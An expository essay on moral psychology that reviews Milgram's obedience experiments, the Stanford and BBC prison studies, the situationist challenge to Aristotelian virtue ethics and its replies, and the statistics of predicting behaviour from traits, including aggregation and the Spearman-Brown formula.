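Milgram's explanation was that a person facing an authority can enter an *agentic state*, in which he sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. Just under 60 per cent of the obedient participants in the recorded interviews did say they had been following instructions. In Caspar's earlier work, people felt less responsible for shocks they gave under orders than for shocks they chose to give.

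But Milgram's obedient participants did not hand over responsibility completely. When he asked them to divide it up, they gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Critics add that the experimenter's first three replies were closer to requests, and that participants always refused at the fourth, the only plain order. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that people can hear a polite request from an authority as a command, and that the fourth reply broke a promise that participants were free to leave. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, since it now fits both giving in to a mild request and resisting a strict order.

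According to a newer theory, *engaged followership*, people obeyed because they identified with the scientific project and thought that continuing was right. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) points out that obedience fell when the experiment was run in Bridgeport instead of at Yale, and fell to 20 per cent when the man giving orders was not a scientist. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the Bridgeport setting, and the experimenter had left the room when the non-scientist took over, which lowers obedience by itself.

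Birney and colleagues also tested the theory online. Participants had to pick an insulting word for each of 30 pictures of groups of people, a task that grew more unpleasant as the groups went from the Ku Klux Klan to a family in a park. In the first study, people continued for an average of 22.8 pictures when they thought they were helping neuroscience and 18.1 when they thought they were helping social science. A second study found a difference in the same direction, but a third, with 382 people, did not. Choosing insults is also very different from shocking a screaming man. In the interviews after Milgram's sessions, fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, and Caspar found no link between identifying with the experimenter and obeying. Commitment to science probably motivated some participants, but the evidence that it motivated most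 of them is weak.

Many people may have wanted to stop but could not face telling the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of different versions of Milgram's experiment, in which an average of 11 per cent of people went to the end when they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55 per cent when they had to confront him. This reluctance resembles the fear of embarrassment that Sabini and Silver thought kept bystanders in their seats. Increasing the shocks gradually would have made objecting harder. Someone who had just given 135 volts had no obvious reason to object to 150, and objecting would have meant admitting that the last shock was wrong too.

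David Kaposi and David Sumeghy recently found that obedient participants often failed to follow the experimenter's instructions. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes their analysis of 136 recorded sessions. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. No obedient participant did this throughout. On average, they skipped or spoiled a step in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for people who later quit, counting only sequences before they quit. The obedient participants' most common violation was reading the next question over the learner's screams, so that he could not hear it and was bound to get it wrong.

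Part of the gap may arise because the quitters left early. Everyone broke fewer rules while the learner was quiet, and that period made up a larger share of the quitters' sessions. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, avoids much of this problem by comparing only sequences in which the learner protested. The obedient talked over him in 28.7 per cent of these sequences, and the eventual quitters in 9.4 per cent.

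Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence as the memory test broke down was a form of coercion. The shocks no longer served their stated purpose, but participants were still expected to give them. In *Please continue*, Kaposi argues that participants could not resist this pressure because they did not recognise it. The tapes cannot show whether he is right, since people might also talk over screams because they are anxious or would rather not hear them. The recordings do count against the view that obedient participants were devoted helpers of science, since many kept giving shocks after they had stopped following the procedure that was supposed to justify them.

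### Who obeyed and who refused

In the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 14 of 40 men refused to continue, although they heard the same screams and faced the same experimenter as the 26 who obeyed to the end. Psychologists have had modest success in finding traits that separate the two groups.

Alan Elms and Milgram (1966) compared 20 men who had obeyed fully with 20 who had refused. The obedient men scored higher on a measure of authoritarianism, roughly a readiness to submit to authority and to condemn those who defy it. A long clinical personality test showed few differences between the groups. Burger measured empathy and the desire for control, and FORRT reports that both had little or no effect.

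Newer studies also connect obedience with respect for authority. In Caspar's experiment, people who gave less moral weight to authority refused more often (*r* = −.26), as did people who gave less weight to purity (*r* = −.30). *The effect of experimenter identification on disobedience* (2026) also links refusal to people's views on authority and to how responsible they felt. Caspar's correlations are about as strong as the .30 that Mischel saw as the usual ceiling, so a questionnaire on authority would only slightly improve a guess about who will refuse.

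Traits that employers and friends usually welcome may even have made people more likely to obey. Laurent Bègue and his co-workers (2015) studied 66 people who had taken part in a French version of the experiment, staged as a television game show. Eight months later, an interviewer telephoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll, which included a short personality test. The more conscientious and agreeable people had given stronger shocks. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because someone who keeps commitments and dislikes upsetting people will find it hard to walk out on an experimenter. The same traits might well keep the shop owner's bookkeeper honest when she has the keys to the safe, but they would be less reassuring if a manager asked her to falsify the accounts.

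### Two simulated prisons

Milgram's participants had someone at their side urging them on. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo seemed to show that ordinary people would become cruel without such urging if they were just given a role. He built a mock prison in the basement of Stanford University's psychology department and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. The guards humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners broke down, and Zimbardo ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks.

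The French researcher Thibault Le Texier later went through the experiment's archive and interviewed 15 participants. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) reports that the guards' regime came from Zimbardo's team, which gave them rules, a daily schedule and instructions on how to treat the prisoners, some of it borrowed from a student project three months earlier. Many guards thought they were there to help the researchers and did not realise that they were being studied too. On one recording, the student acting as warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo replied that the guards had received only general guidance and had come up with the cruel treatment themselves.

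If Le Texier is right, the guards acted more like Milgram's participants, doing what a researcher seemed to want for the sake of his study. Even Zimbardo's account does not show that the role determined what the guards did. By his description, only about a third were cruel, while others were strict but fair and a few did the prisoners small favours.

The volunteers may also have been unusual. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements, one for a "psychological study of prison life", as Zimbardo had, and one that didn't mention prison. The people who answered the first scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism and lower on empathy. Randomly assigning volunteers to be guards or prisoners makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not typical of people in general.

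In December 2001 Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, who later developed the theory of engaged followership, set up another mock prison, which the BBC filmed. They assigned five men to be guards and ten to be prisoners, and let the guards decide how to keep order. The guards were uncomfortable with their power and never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners became more united, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the guards' rule. Both groups then tried to live as a commune. When that began to fail, some of the men planned a harsher regime with themselves in charge, and the researchers stopped the study on the eighth day.

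Reicher and Haslam concluded that people act on a role only when they identify with the group it belongs to, rather than slipping into it automatically. The study is weak evidence for that theory because it had only 15 participants, all men who knew they would be on television, and Zimbardo dismissed it on those grounds. It is better evidence against Zimbardo's own claim, because the BBC's guards had uniforms, keys and prisoners, like the Stanford guards. Without a warden urging them to be tough, they lost control of the prison in less than a week.

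## The argument from the experiments against virtue, and the replies

As far as anyone knew, most of the people who walked past a groaning man or went to 450 volts were ordinary and decent. Gilbert Harman and John Doris concluded that such people typically lack virtues like compassion, and that this is a serious problem for moral philosophers who follow Aristotle. Their argument has two stages, one about psychology and one about ethics. In a form adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs:

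1. If most people had virtues as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving virtuously across many kinds of situation.
2. Suitable experiments do not show this.
3. So most people do not have virtues as global traits.
4. Aristotelian virtue ethics relies on people having such traits.
5. So Aristotelian virtue ethics is in trouble.

The first stage is valid, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 has to accept 3. The second is looser. Doris grants that a theory can describe people wrongly and still be right about how they should live. But virtue ethicists had often claimed a more lifelike psychology than their rivals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006), and they lose that advantage if hardly anyone has the traits they describe.

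### How strong a conclusion the data support

Doris claims that most people lack the virtues, though he allows that a few have them. Critics often take him and Harman to be making the stronger claim that character traits do not exist. Harman did write in 1999 that there may be "no such thing as character", but taken literally, that would mean people do not differ in their lasting dispositions, which neither side believes. The claim that nobody has ever had a virtue is weaker than that, but no experiment on a few dozen people could establish it. A weaker claim than Doris's is that we have no good evidence that most people have the virtues.

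The experiments support the weakest claim comfortably. Whether they support Doris's depends on how reliably a virtuous person has to act. Suppose a share *c* of people are compassionate, and each of them helps in some situation with probability *p*. Even if nobody else helps, the share of people who help is at least *c* × *p*, so

*c* ≤ (share who help) / *p*

When students sat with a passive stranger, 7 per cent helped the woman in the next room. If compassionate people would help half the time in that situation, at most 14 per cent of people are compassionate. But the combined bystander experiments suggest that about 35 per cent of people help when others are present. That raises the limit to 70 per cent, so most people could be compassionate. The limit falls to 39 per cent only if compassionate people would help nine times in ten.

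Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, separates virtues by how much consistency they demand. A husband who resists 80 per cent of his opportunities to cheat is not faithful, but someone who gives to charity on 20 per cent of occasions may well be charitable. Alfano concedes that psychological studies are weaker evidence against the less demanding virtues. Most of Harman and Doris's evidence concerns compassion, which is probably one of these virtues, so a person could have it despite often failing to act on it.

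### Why it matters that the influences are trivial

Harman and Doris therefore appeal to what the failures depended on, not just how many there were. A compassionate person may pass up many chances to help, but whether she helps should depend at least partly on how badly she is needed, what she would have to give up and what else she has promised to do, and not on whether she has just found a coin in a telephone booth.

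Alfano contrasts such influences with temptations. A temptation is a reason to do something wrong, as an unguarded wallet is a reason to steal, and everyone already knew that people give in to temptation. Background noise and a passing mood give nobody a reason to do wrong, so if they change moral conduct, people are failing to respond to moral reasons even when nothing tempts them.

Alfano imagines a man called Romo who would risk his life to save a stranger from any kind of danger, such as a train, a charging bull or a murderer with a knife, but only when he is in a good mood. Schlomo would do the same, but only when he is not in a good mood. Alfano denies that either man is courageous, because the stranger's danger is the same reason to act whatever the rescuer's mood. Someone who had met Romo only on good days would have seen him attempt every rescue.

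The evidence that trivial influences change behavior is too weak to support the argument. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect of the dime, and the experiments on noise were small. The results on obedience and bystanders are firmer, but the influences in those experiments were not all trivial. Milgram's experimenter insisted that the session must go on, and Doris himself calls the pressure in the laboratory "relatively intense". A companion's calm is not trivial either, because it is evidence about whether anyone needs help. The wall that hid Milgram's learner may be the best example of a morally irrelevant feature with a large effect.

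Defenders of the argument reply that it rests on many converging findings, and that most scientists in the field accept that behaviour varies strongly with the situation. That is true, but behaviour could vary this way because people respond to things that matter.

### Whether the experiments were fair tests

Gopal Sreenivasan's *Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the data for the sake of argument but disputes the second premise, arguing that the experimental situations were not suitable tests of character. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, sets out Sreenivasan's three requirements for such a test. The participant must see the situation as calling for the virtue, the behaviour must be central to that virtue, and there must be no strong moral reason to act otherwise.

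Sreenivasan applied these to Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. A child who pockets loose change may not think of it as stealing, and what people do with money they find is a marginal part of honesty anyway. A child who lies about what a classmate did may be protecting him. Kristjánsson (2008), in *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, reports a similar objection from the psychologist William Damon, who thought children who copied answers might have seen themselves as helping their friends.

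Montmarquet rejects the first requirement. Part of being generous is seeing that a situation calls for generosity, so a student who fails to see that a man slumped in a doorway needs help shows a lack of virtue. Sreenivasan's requirement would also make virtue less useful for prediction. If honesty guides people only once they have recognised that honesty is at stake, it guides them least reliably in unfamiliar situations, where this is hardest to recognise.

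Montmarquet objects that experiments hide differences in how much pressure people can withstand. He compares them to police stings. Taking a bribe reveals something about a man's character if the average person would have refused it, but little if the bribe was enormous. Researchers could likewise test how late a student has to be before he stops helping. Milgram's voltages were roughly this kind of scale, and his participants stopped at different points on it.

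He adds that character shows in the projects people take on and the situations they enter. Thrifty people avoid debt, and honest people tend to keep out of situations where they would have to lie. A philanthropist absorbed in a grand scheme may be no quicker than anyone else to pick up dropped papers. This is plausible, and it explains how someone can have a long record of good conduct without being unusually resistant to pressure. But such a record is a poorer guide to what they will do in a situation they did not choose.

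Doris also cites a case from outside the laboratory, that of Wirths, a Nazi doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after it had become illegal and later committed war crimes at Auschwitz. According to the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, on whom Doris relies, doctors there could refuse to take part in atrocities without being punished. A single case shows only that decency under pressure can fail to carry over to a new setting, not how often it does. But critics cannot dismiss it as an artefact of a brief, artificial experiment.

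### Competing virtues and the fear of embarrassment

Perhaps the participants were acting on a different virtue. Kristjánsson gives the example of a temperate man who accepts a huge slice of cake because refusing would hurt his grandmother. Similarly, Milgram's participants may have been cooperative and respectful of authority, and the seminarians who were late may have been keeping a promise to be on time.

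This reply fits some of the results, but not the seminarians who never realized that the man might need help, and no virtue consists in helping only after finding a coin. Kristjánsson grants that Milgram's participants took cooperation too far. In Aristotle's account, practical wisdom is supposed to settle conflicts between cooperation and compassion, so someone who puts a memory experiment ahead of a screaming man lacks part of virtue. The reply also makes conduct harder to predict. If a person is both compassionate and cooperative, her friends may not learn which trait she will act on until she has to choose.

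Sabini and Silver, who explained bystanders' inaction by fear of embarrassment, objected more generally to talk of "situational forces", as though situations caused behaviour without people's thoughts playing a part. Kristjánsson reports that they traced the failures to two weaknesses: people give in to confident experts who speak for an institution, and they follow what the apparently reasonable people around them are doing.

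If Sabini and Silver are right, a few familiar motives explain a long list of odd influences on behavior. Their account explains why people fail better than the situationists' does, but it is compatible with the conclusion that most people lack the virtues. Sabini and Silver accept that morally insignificant features of a situation influence what people do, and someone who leaves a woman under a bookcase for fear of looking foolish is neither brave nor compassionate.

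### If virtue was always rare

The most common reply accepts the first stage of the argument and rejects the second. Plato and Aristotle thought that few people become virtuous. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid bad actions because they fear punishment, and he placed most people between those who give in to temptation and those who resist it by force of will. On this view, Milgram's results are about what an Aristotelian should expect. Some defenders add that the obedient participants' distress shows they were weak-willed people who wanted to do right and had therefore begun to develop virtue.

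Kristjánsson thinks the experiments are mildly encouraging, because they suggest that 20 to 30 per cent of people have robust virtues. However, that estimate relies on taking a single good act as proof of a trait. A man who refused to go on giving shocks might still have ignored a crash in the next room, so the share of people who pass one test is weak evidence of how many would pass them all.

Alfano calls this reply "the dodge" and argues that it gives up much of what made virtue ethics attractive. If hardly anyone is virtuous, virtues explain and predict little of what people do. Its defenders also have to explain how the few become virtuous. Several compare virtue to a skill acquired through long practice, but expertise is usually narrow. People with an expert memory for baseball facts, for instance, have no such advantage with other material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also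 points out that some of the failures were failures of minimal decency, which nobody thinks should be rare.

The reply that virtue is rare also makes it harder to decide whom to trust. Suppose one person in ten is compassionate, and that compassionate people pass a demanding test 95 per cent of the time, while everyone else passes it half the time. A stranger who passes once then has only a 17 per cent chance of being compassionate. Five passes would raise that to 73 per cent if the tests were independent, but if all five were alike, a local trait could produce the same record. Good conduct in a situation where almost everyone behaves well is almost no evidence of virtue. An employer who believes that virtue is rare should therefore think that an unknown applicant probably lacks it, even after years of blameless work in an easy job.

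### Whether virtue can be judged from outside

Other Aristotelians object that Harman and Doris attacked a crude picture of character. Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that virtues are dispositions to judge, feel and act appropriately, and that they depend on practical wisdom. On this view, a virtuous person's conduct is consistent with her own values and plans, though it may look erratic to others. For example, someone who lies to a prying neighbour but tells a friend a painful truth may be acting on one settled view of when honesty matters.

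Kristjánsson uses an example to show why behaviour alone can mislead us about character. A distressed girl asks ten people at a bus stop for 80p to get home, and five give her money. One of the five waits until more people are watching. Another is hard up but passionately hands over a £50 note, which Aristotle would call wasteful. A third feels nothing for her and gives on principle. Only the remaining two are generous in Aristotle's sense, but an experimenter would have counted all five as generous.

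Kristjánsson means this as a defence of character, and it does show that counting good acts is a poor way to measure virtue. But in his example the count overstates virtue, so if experimenters had examined people's motives, they might have found even less compassion than Harman and Doris did.

Julia Annas also preferred to start from a person's own account of her actions. She wrote that she does not discover whether she is generous by calculating probabilities. Alfano answers that people are unreliable judges of their own reasons. In research by Jonathan Haidt, people condemned an imagined act and usually stood by their verdict even after learning that none of their reasons applied. Those people were judging somebody else's conduct, so the research is only indirect evidence about how well people know their own motives.

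Doris says that "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely" would be an uninspiring epitaph. He also doubts that moral perception is any steadier than behaviour, since hurry seems to have kept some seminarians from noticing the man's need. Reasoning can be just as unsteady. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two ways of fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble.

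Feelings may be steadier than behaviour. Kristjánsson cites evidence that the maturity of participants' moral reasoning did not predict who quit Milgram's experiment, but was related to how much they had wanted to quit. This supports the idea that character involves more than behaviour, though wanting to quit would not have helped the victim if the shocks had been real.

Kamtekar is probably right about what virtue is, but her account makes it harder to use past conduct as evidence. An observer has to know a person's values and how she sees each situation before he can tell whether she is being consistent. He also has to avoid excusing every lapse, because almost any pattern of behaviour looks consistent given some outlook.

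### When stress or unfamiliarity blocks a trait

In *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, Piovarchy (2023) distinguishes lacking a trait from being temporarily unable to show it. A skilled pianist with frozen fingers plays badly but has not lost her skill. In the same way, stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity can reduce people's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Piovarchy concludes that some of the best-known experiments were not proper tests of character.

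This excuse would be empty if the bad behaviour were the only evidence of a blocked capacity. In *Situationism, capacities and culpability* (2022), Piovarchy criticises attempts to infer reduced capacity from how many people do wrong. The argument in the later paper depends on the claim that these conditions impair people's responses to many kinds of reasons in many settings, which researchers can check separately. The argument fits Milgram's laboratory and the crash in the next room, which were strange, tense or hard to interpret, but not the telephone booth, where nothing was stressful and anyone could see how to help a stranger who had dropped some papers.

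Piovarchy's reply is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's view that the most terrifying dangers are the best test of courage. It also excludes many of the situations that Doris considers informative, which makes it difficult to tell who has a virtue.

Even if the reply succeeds, it gives little reason to trust people in new situations. A person who holds great power for the first time is likely to be stressed, unsure what is going on and without experience to draw on. If these conditions block virtue, she may behave badly just when others most depend on her virtue, even though she still has it. If the reply is right, people who have the virtue should behave better once the situation is familiar, but people who lack it should not. The classic experiments cannot test this, because each participant usually faced the situation only once.

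### Virtue as a guide, and virtue that depends on others

*Lack of Character* put more weight on a practical question Doris had already discussed in 1998, whether an ideal of virtue is useful to people who don't have the traits. When Milgram described his experiment to people and asked how far they would go, the average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go past 300. Doris thinks such confidence is dangerous because people who trust their characters walk into situations they should avoid.

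He gives the example of a married person whose flirtatious colleague suggests dinner and wine while the spouse is away. A perfectly virtuous person could safely go, but an ordinary person who copied her might have an affair. The ordinary person would do better to ask for her advice, which would be to stay at home. To give that advice, she would have to know how ordinary people behave at such dinners, so even those who take virtue as their ideal need the psychology of situations.

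Most of the replies do not refute this version, because it requires only that people overestimate how well they will behave. But it does not show that talk of character is useless. Yang (2016), in *Virtues, vices, and situations*, argues that calling people honest or kind serves purposes in moral life that attributing local traits to them cannot, and that managing situations is helpful but not a sufficient basis for ethics.

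In 2000, Maria Merritt drew a different lesson from the experiments. Upton (2009) explains in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology* that Merritt accepted that conduct depends on circumstances and pointed out that this is as true of good conduct as of bad. Virtue ethicists had traditionally wanted virtues to be self-sufficient, so that a good person would act well in any company. Merritt argued that people could achieve this only by withdrawing from the relationships that make up much of a good life. She defended virtues that a person's social surroundings help to sustain.

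On Merritt's view, a bookkeeper who has stayed honest for twenty years among colleagues who expect honesty may have a real virtue, even though she could not have stayed honest without them. Her record is good evidence that she will stay honest while she works among such people, but weaker evidence once she has been promoted above everyone who used to question her figures.

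## How well traits predict a single act and a run of acts

If the bookkeeper's record is weaker evidence after her promotion, her employer will want to know how much weaker. The famous experiments on helping and obedience don't measure this, but psychologists have also tested the same people in several situations.

### Children's honesty in the 1920s

Hartshorne and May published the first results of their honesty tests in 1928. According to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, they gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie, apparently without risk of getting caught, and secretly recorded what each child did. They tested each kind of dishonesty in several ways. For example, a child might have a chance to steal money at a party, during a game or in the classroom.

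Hartshorne and May found correlations of −.003 to .312 between their tests of children's honesty, so knowing that a child had cheated in class helped only a little in guessing whether he would steal at a party. They concluded that there was little support for a stable inner disposition to be honest or dishonest, and that deceit depended mainly on the situation. However, none of the correlations was clearly negative, so a child's conduct on one test was weak rather than misleading evidence about the others.

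The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1937 that lying and stealing might not belong to the same trait for every child. A child might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, because his parents gave him plenty of pocket money. If the child regularly behaved this way, Allport thought, he should not be called inconsistent. Allport may have been right, but an observer who had only seen the child leave money alone would have been mistaken to trust his word.

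Allport also pointed out that a correlation describes a group and not its members. Suppose that 23 per cent of children are perfectly consistent across honesty tests, half of them always honest and half always dishonest, while the other 77 per cent act as if they tossed a coin each time. Any two tests would then correlate at .23, well within the range that Hartshorne and May found. The same figure could arise if no child was perfectly consistent and each only leaned one way or the other. The low correlations show that most children's conduct was hard to predict from a single test, but they don't show whether a minority had a firm character.

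### What a correlation of .30 is worth

Mischel's 1968 review covered many traits besides honesty. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by the personality psychologist David Funder (W. W. Norton), sums up the resulting claim that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceed .30, or at most .40. Mischel called the usual figure the "personality coefficient".

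He made an exception for intelligence, where he found consistency. His ceiling summarized the results psychologists had obtained by then, so better measures could in principle exceed it.

Critics of traits often square the correlation. The square of .30 is .09, so they say that traits explain only 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour (the average squared distance from the mean). The arithmetic is correct. But if everyone in a study faced the same situation, the other 91 per cent comes from everything else that differed between them, including moods, other traits, how each person understood the situation, and measurement error. The situation by itself cannot explain any of it.

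Squaring can also make a useful relationship look negligible. In 1982 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed a simple table for showing what a correlation means in practice. Imagine 200 people who each find a wallet. Half of them return it, and half have above-average scores on a test of honesty. If the test and the behaviour correlate at .30, the numbers are:

| Honesty score | Returned the wallet | Kept it |
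|---|---|---|
| Above average | 65 | 35 |
| Below average | 35 | 65 |

Someone who predicted that the high scorers would return the wallet and the low scorers would keep it would be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. With a correlation of .40, they would be right 70 per cent of the time, which Funder thinks would be useful to an employer deciding whom to put through an expensive training programme.

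The table somewhat overstates how well traits predict conduct. It is exact only when both measures have two outcomes and people divide evenly on each. If .30 is instead the correlation between two graded scores with the usual bell-shaped spread, and we split each score at the middle, the prediction is right about 60 per cent of the time. If we want to predict exactly how honest one person will be on such a scale, knowing her test score reduces the typical error by only about 5 per cent. A correlation of .30 can be valuable to someone who makes hundreds of choices between people, but it is not much help to a shop owner deciding whether to trust one bookkeeper with the safe.

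### The effects of situations on the same scale

Many psychologists took the low correlations for traits to mean that situations were much more powerful. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer checked this by converting the results of some of the best-known experiments in social psychology into correlations. The table shows the correlations without their signs.

| What the researchers varied | What they measured | Size of *r* |
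|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling someone that a dull task was fun | Change of attitude | .36 |
| How late the seminarians were | Helping | .39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | .38 |
| How isolated Milgram's learner was from the teacher | Obedience | .42 |
| How close Milgram's experimenter was | Obedience | .36 |

These effects are about as large as the upper limit that situationists had set for correlations between traits and behaviour. So anyone impressed by the effect of hurry on the seminarians can't dismiss a trait because it correlates with behaviour at only .40. Funder adds that the altitude of a weather station correlates with its average temperature at only −.34, yet nobody doubts that it tends to be colder higher up.

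However, the size of a situation's effect depends heavily on which situations a researcher compares. In Milgram's laboratory, 92.5 per cent of people went to 450 volts when someone else pressed the switches, and 10 per cent did when two other teachers refused to go on. On Funder and Ozer's scale, the difference between those two versions is a correlation of about .83. The correlation for a trait also depends on how much the people in the study differ. A sample of seminarians will probably show a weaker link between honesty scores and stealing than a sample that also includes convicted swindlers. Comparing one correlation for a trait with one for a situation therefore can't settle whether people or situations matter more.

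Funder and Ozer had also picked classic experiments, which are likely to have unusually large effects. In a broad 2003 review cited in W. W. Norton's chapter, Richard and co-workers found an average effect of .21 in social psychology, with about two-thirds of effects between .06 and .36. They put the effect of a good mood on helping at .26. Isen and Levin's figures for the dime in the telephone booth work out to an effect of about .85, which is another reason to distrust them.

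The true average for situations may be higher or lower than .21. The review included differences between groups of people, such as women's tendency to smile more than men, so its average may not reflect situations alone. Published effects are also often too large, because journals have preferred striking results. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, reports that only a quarter of the social psychology experiments in a large 2015 replication project could be repeated successfully. The same preference may have inflated the published correlations for traits.

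Funder and Ozer's comparison is a good reply to the claim that situations affect behavior far more than traits do, but it does not make conduct easier to predict from character. If situations and traits each correlate with behavior at about .40, someone who knows only a person's traits will still often be wrong about what she does next.

### Why averages are easier to predict

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that researchers had been testing traits unfairly. They usually compared a trait with one act, or one act with another. But a single act reflects many passing influences, such as a headache or a noisy room. Epstein proposed *aggregation*, averaging a person's behaviour over many occasions so that these influences cancel out.

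Epstein used four studies to support the idea that averaging over more days gives a more stable measure of a person. In the first, people recorded their emotions every day for about a month. For pleasant emotions such as happiness and calm, the correlation between the first day and the second was .36. When Epstein averaged each person's odd days and even days separately, the correlation between the two averages was .88. In the second study, an acquaintance recorded each person's sociable and impulsive behaviour for two weeks, and the third included objective measures that ranged from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor. Longer averages were more stable in both. In the fourth study, averages over 14 days also correlated substantially with standard personality questionnaires.

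A formula from the theory of mental tests, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of this improvement. Suppose that any two acts correlate at *r*, and that each act's score has a variance of 1. If lasting differences between people are the only thing the acts have in common, these differences account for *r* of the variance, and influences peculiar to the occasion account for the remaining 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* acts leaves the lasting part unchanged but shrinks the rest to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The lasting part's share of the average is then *r* divided by *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*, which simplifies to

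*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is also the correlation we should expect between the averages of two separate sets of *k* acts. For nine honesty tests that correlate with one another at .23, it is 2.07 / 2.84, or .73. For Epstein's averages of about 15 days, with a correlation of .36 between single days, the formula gives .89, and he found .88.

Traits measured by questionnaire also predict averages better than single acts. In *Act Frequency Approach* (1983), David Buss and Kenneth Craik treat a trait as a summary of what someone has done. If one person performs more dominant acts than another in a week, they would predict that he will continue to do so. In an earlier study, which Krahe describes, they asked people how often they had performed each of 100 dominant acts. Scores on dominance questionnaires correlated with single acts at only about .10 to .20, but with a combined score for the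 25 acts that judges considered most typical of dominance at .31 to .67. Because the participants reported their own acts, some of this agreement may reflect a consistent self-image rather than consistent behaviour.

Aggregation helps explain why people believe firmly in character even though the correlations between single acts are low. A close friend has watched someone act hundreds of times and has a good idea of his average behavior. She is usually right when she says he is generally kind, and this may make her too confident about what he will do on a particular occasion.

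It also has a weakness as evidence for traits, because the formula turns almost any positive correlation into a large one if *k* is big enough. If single acts correlated at only .05, an observer could learn almost nothing about the next act from one act, yet averages of 100 acts would correlate at .84. Doris and Harman could therefore accept all of Epstein's results and still deny that people behave consistently from one act to the next.

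Also, not everyone has a stable average. Epstein calculated the stability of pleasant emotions separately for each participant and found that it ranged from .13 to .95. Even a long record may be a poor guide to someone at the low end of that range.

### The limit on predicting one new act

The correlation of .73 for nine honesty tests does not mean that a child's average predicts the tenth test at .73. The tenth test is a single act, and its own passing influences have not cancelled out. The correlation between an average of *k* acts and one new act is

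*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The correlation between the average of *k* tests and a new act is the variance they share, *r*, which comes from the lasting part of behavior, divided by the standard deviation of each. The new act's standard deviation is 1, and the average's is the square root of its variance, *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. With *r* = .23 and nine tests, the correlation is .23 / .56, or .41.

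As *k* grows, (1 − *r*)/*k* shrinks towards zero and the correlation approaches *r*/√*r*, which is √*r*. The table gives the values of both formulas for *r* = .23.

| Acts observed | Their average with another such average | Their average with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 3 | .47 | .33 |
| 9 | .73 | .41 |
| 25 | .88 | .45 |
| 100 | .97 | .47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .48 |

Once an observer has seen 25 of a person's acts, seeing more barely improves a prediction of the next one. An observer with unlimited records would know each person's average exactly, but would still not know what will influence her on the next occasion. If single acts correlated at .30 instead of .23, the limit on the correlation between a person's record and her next act would rise only to .55.

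These limits apply to predictions for a whole group, and a record can be much more informative about the few people with extreme scores. Half of the imaginary children pass any given test. If 23 per cent are perfectly consistent and the rest have an even chance of passing each test, a child who has been honest on all nine tests is almost certainly one of the consistent ones, and will be honest on the tenth about 99 times in 100. If the children's tendencies to be honest instead vary smoothly between the two extremes, that child will be honest on the tenth about 86 times in 100. Under either assumption, a child who was honest on five of the nine has close to an even chance of being honest on the tenth. A perfect record can therefore justify a confident prediction even when the overall correlation is modest, provided that many other people failed the same tests.

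Funder argues that long-run averages are what most people care about. Someone choosing a room-mate or an employee wants to know how that person will generally behave, and calling someone friendly isn't meant to predict what they will do on a particular afternoon. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, William Fleeson similarly argues that situationists are right that traits predict momentary behaviour weakly, and that their opponents are right that traits predict trends very well.

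Whether this is reassuring depends on how the harm would occur. If a bookkeeper's small acts of honesty and carelessness add up over the years, her employer does care about the average, and the high correlations in the table's middle column are relevant. If she could ruin the business with one theft, he needs to predict a single act, and the right-hand column is relevant.

### When the new act is of a different kind

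Both formulas assume that the new acts come from the same pool of situations as the old ones. Epstein's comparison of odd and even days meets this condition almost perfectly. A student who sees the same friends and attends the same classes all month faces much the same mix of situations on both sets of days, so her average may be stable partly because her daily life changes little.

Mischel and Philip Peake made a similar objection in 1982, using observations of college students' conscientiousness and friendliness. They found that averaging over repeated occasions made the measure of each kind of behaviour much more stable, but averaging over different kinds of conscientious or friendly behaviour did not improve consistency between kinds in the same way. They also thought that averaging across situations threw away the most interesting information, which was how each person adjusted to different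 circumstances.

The objection was too strong. James Conley, and separately Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson, reanalysed the same observations and found substantially more consistency. In another study, Ed Diener and Randy Larsen found that the responses most stable over time were also the most consistent across situations, although stability tended to be somewhat higher than consistency. Krahe concludes that aggregation can improve the evidence for both stability and consistency.

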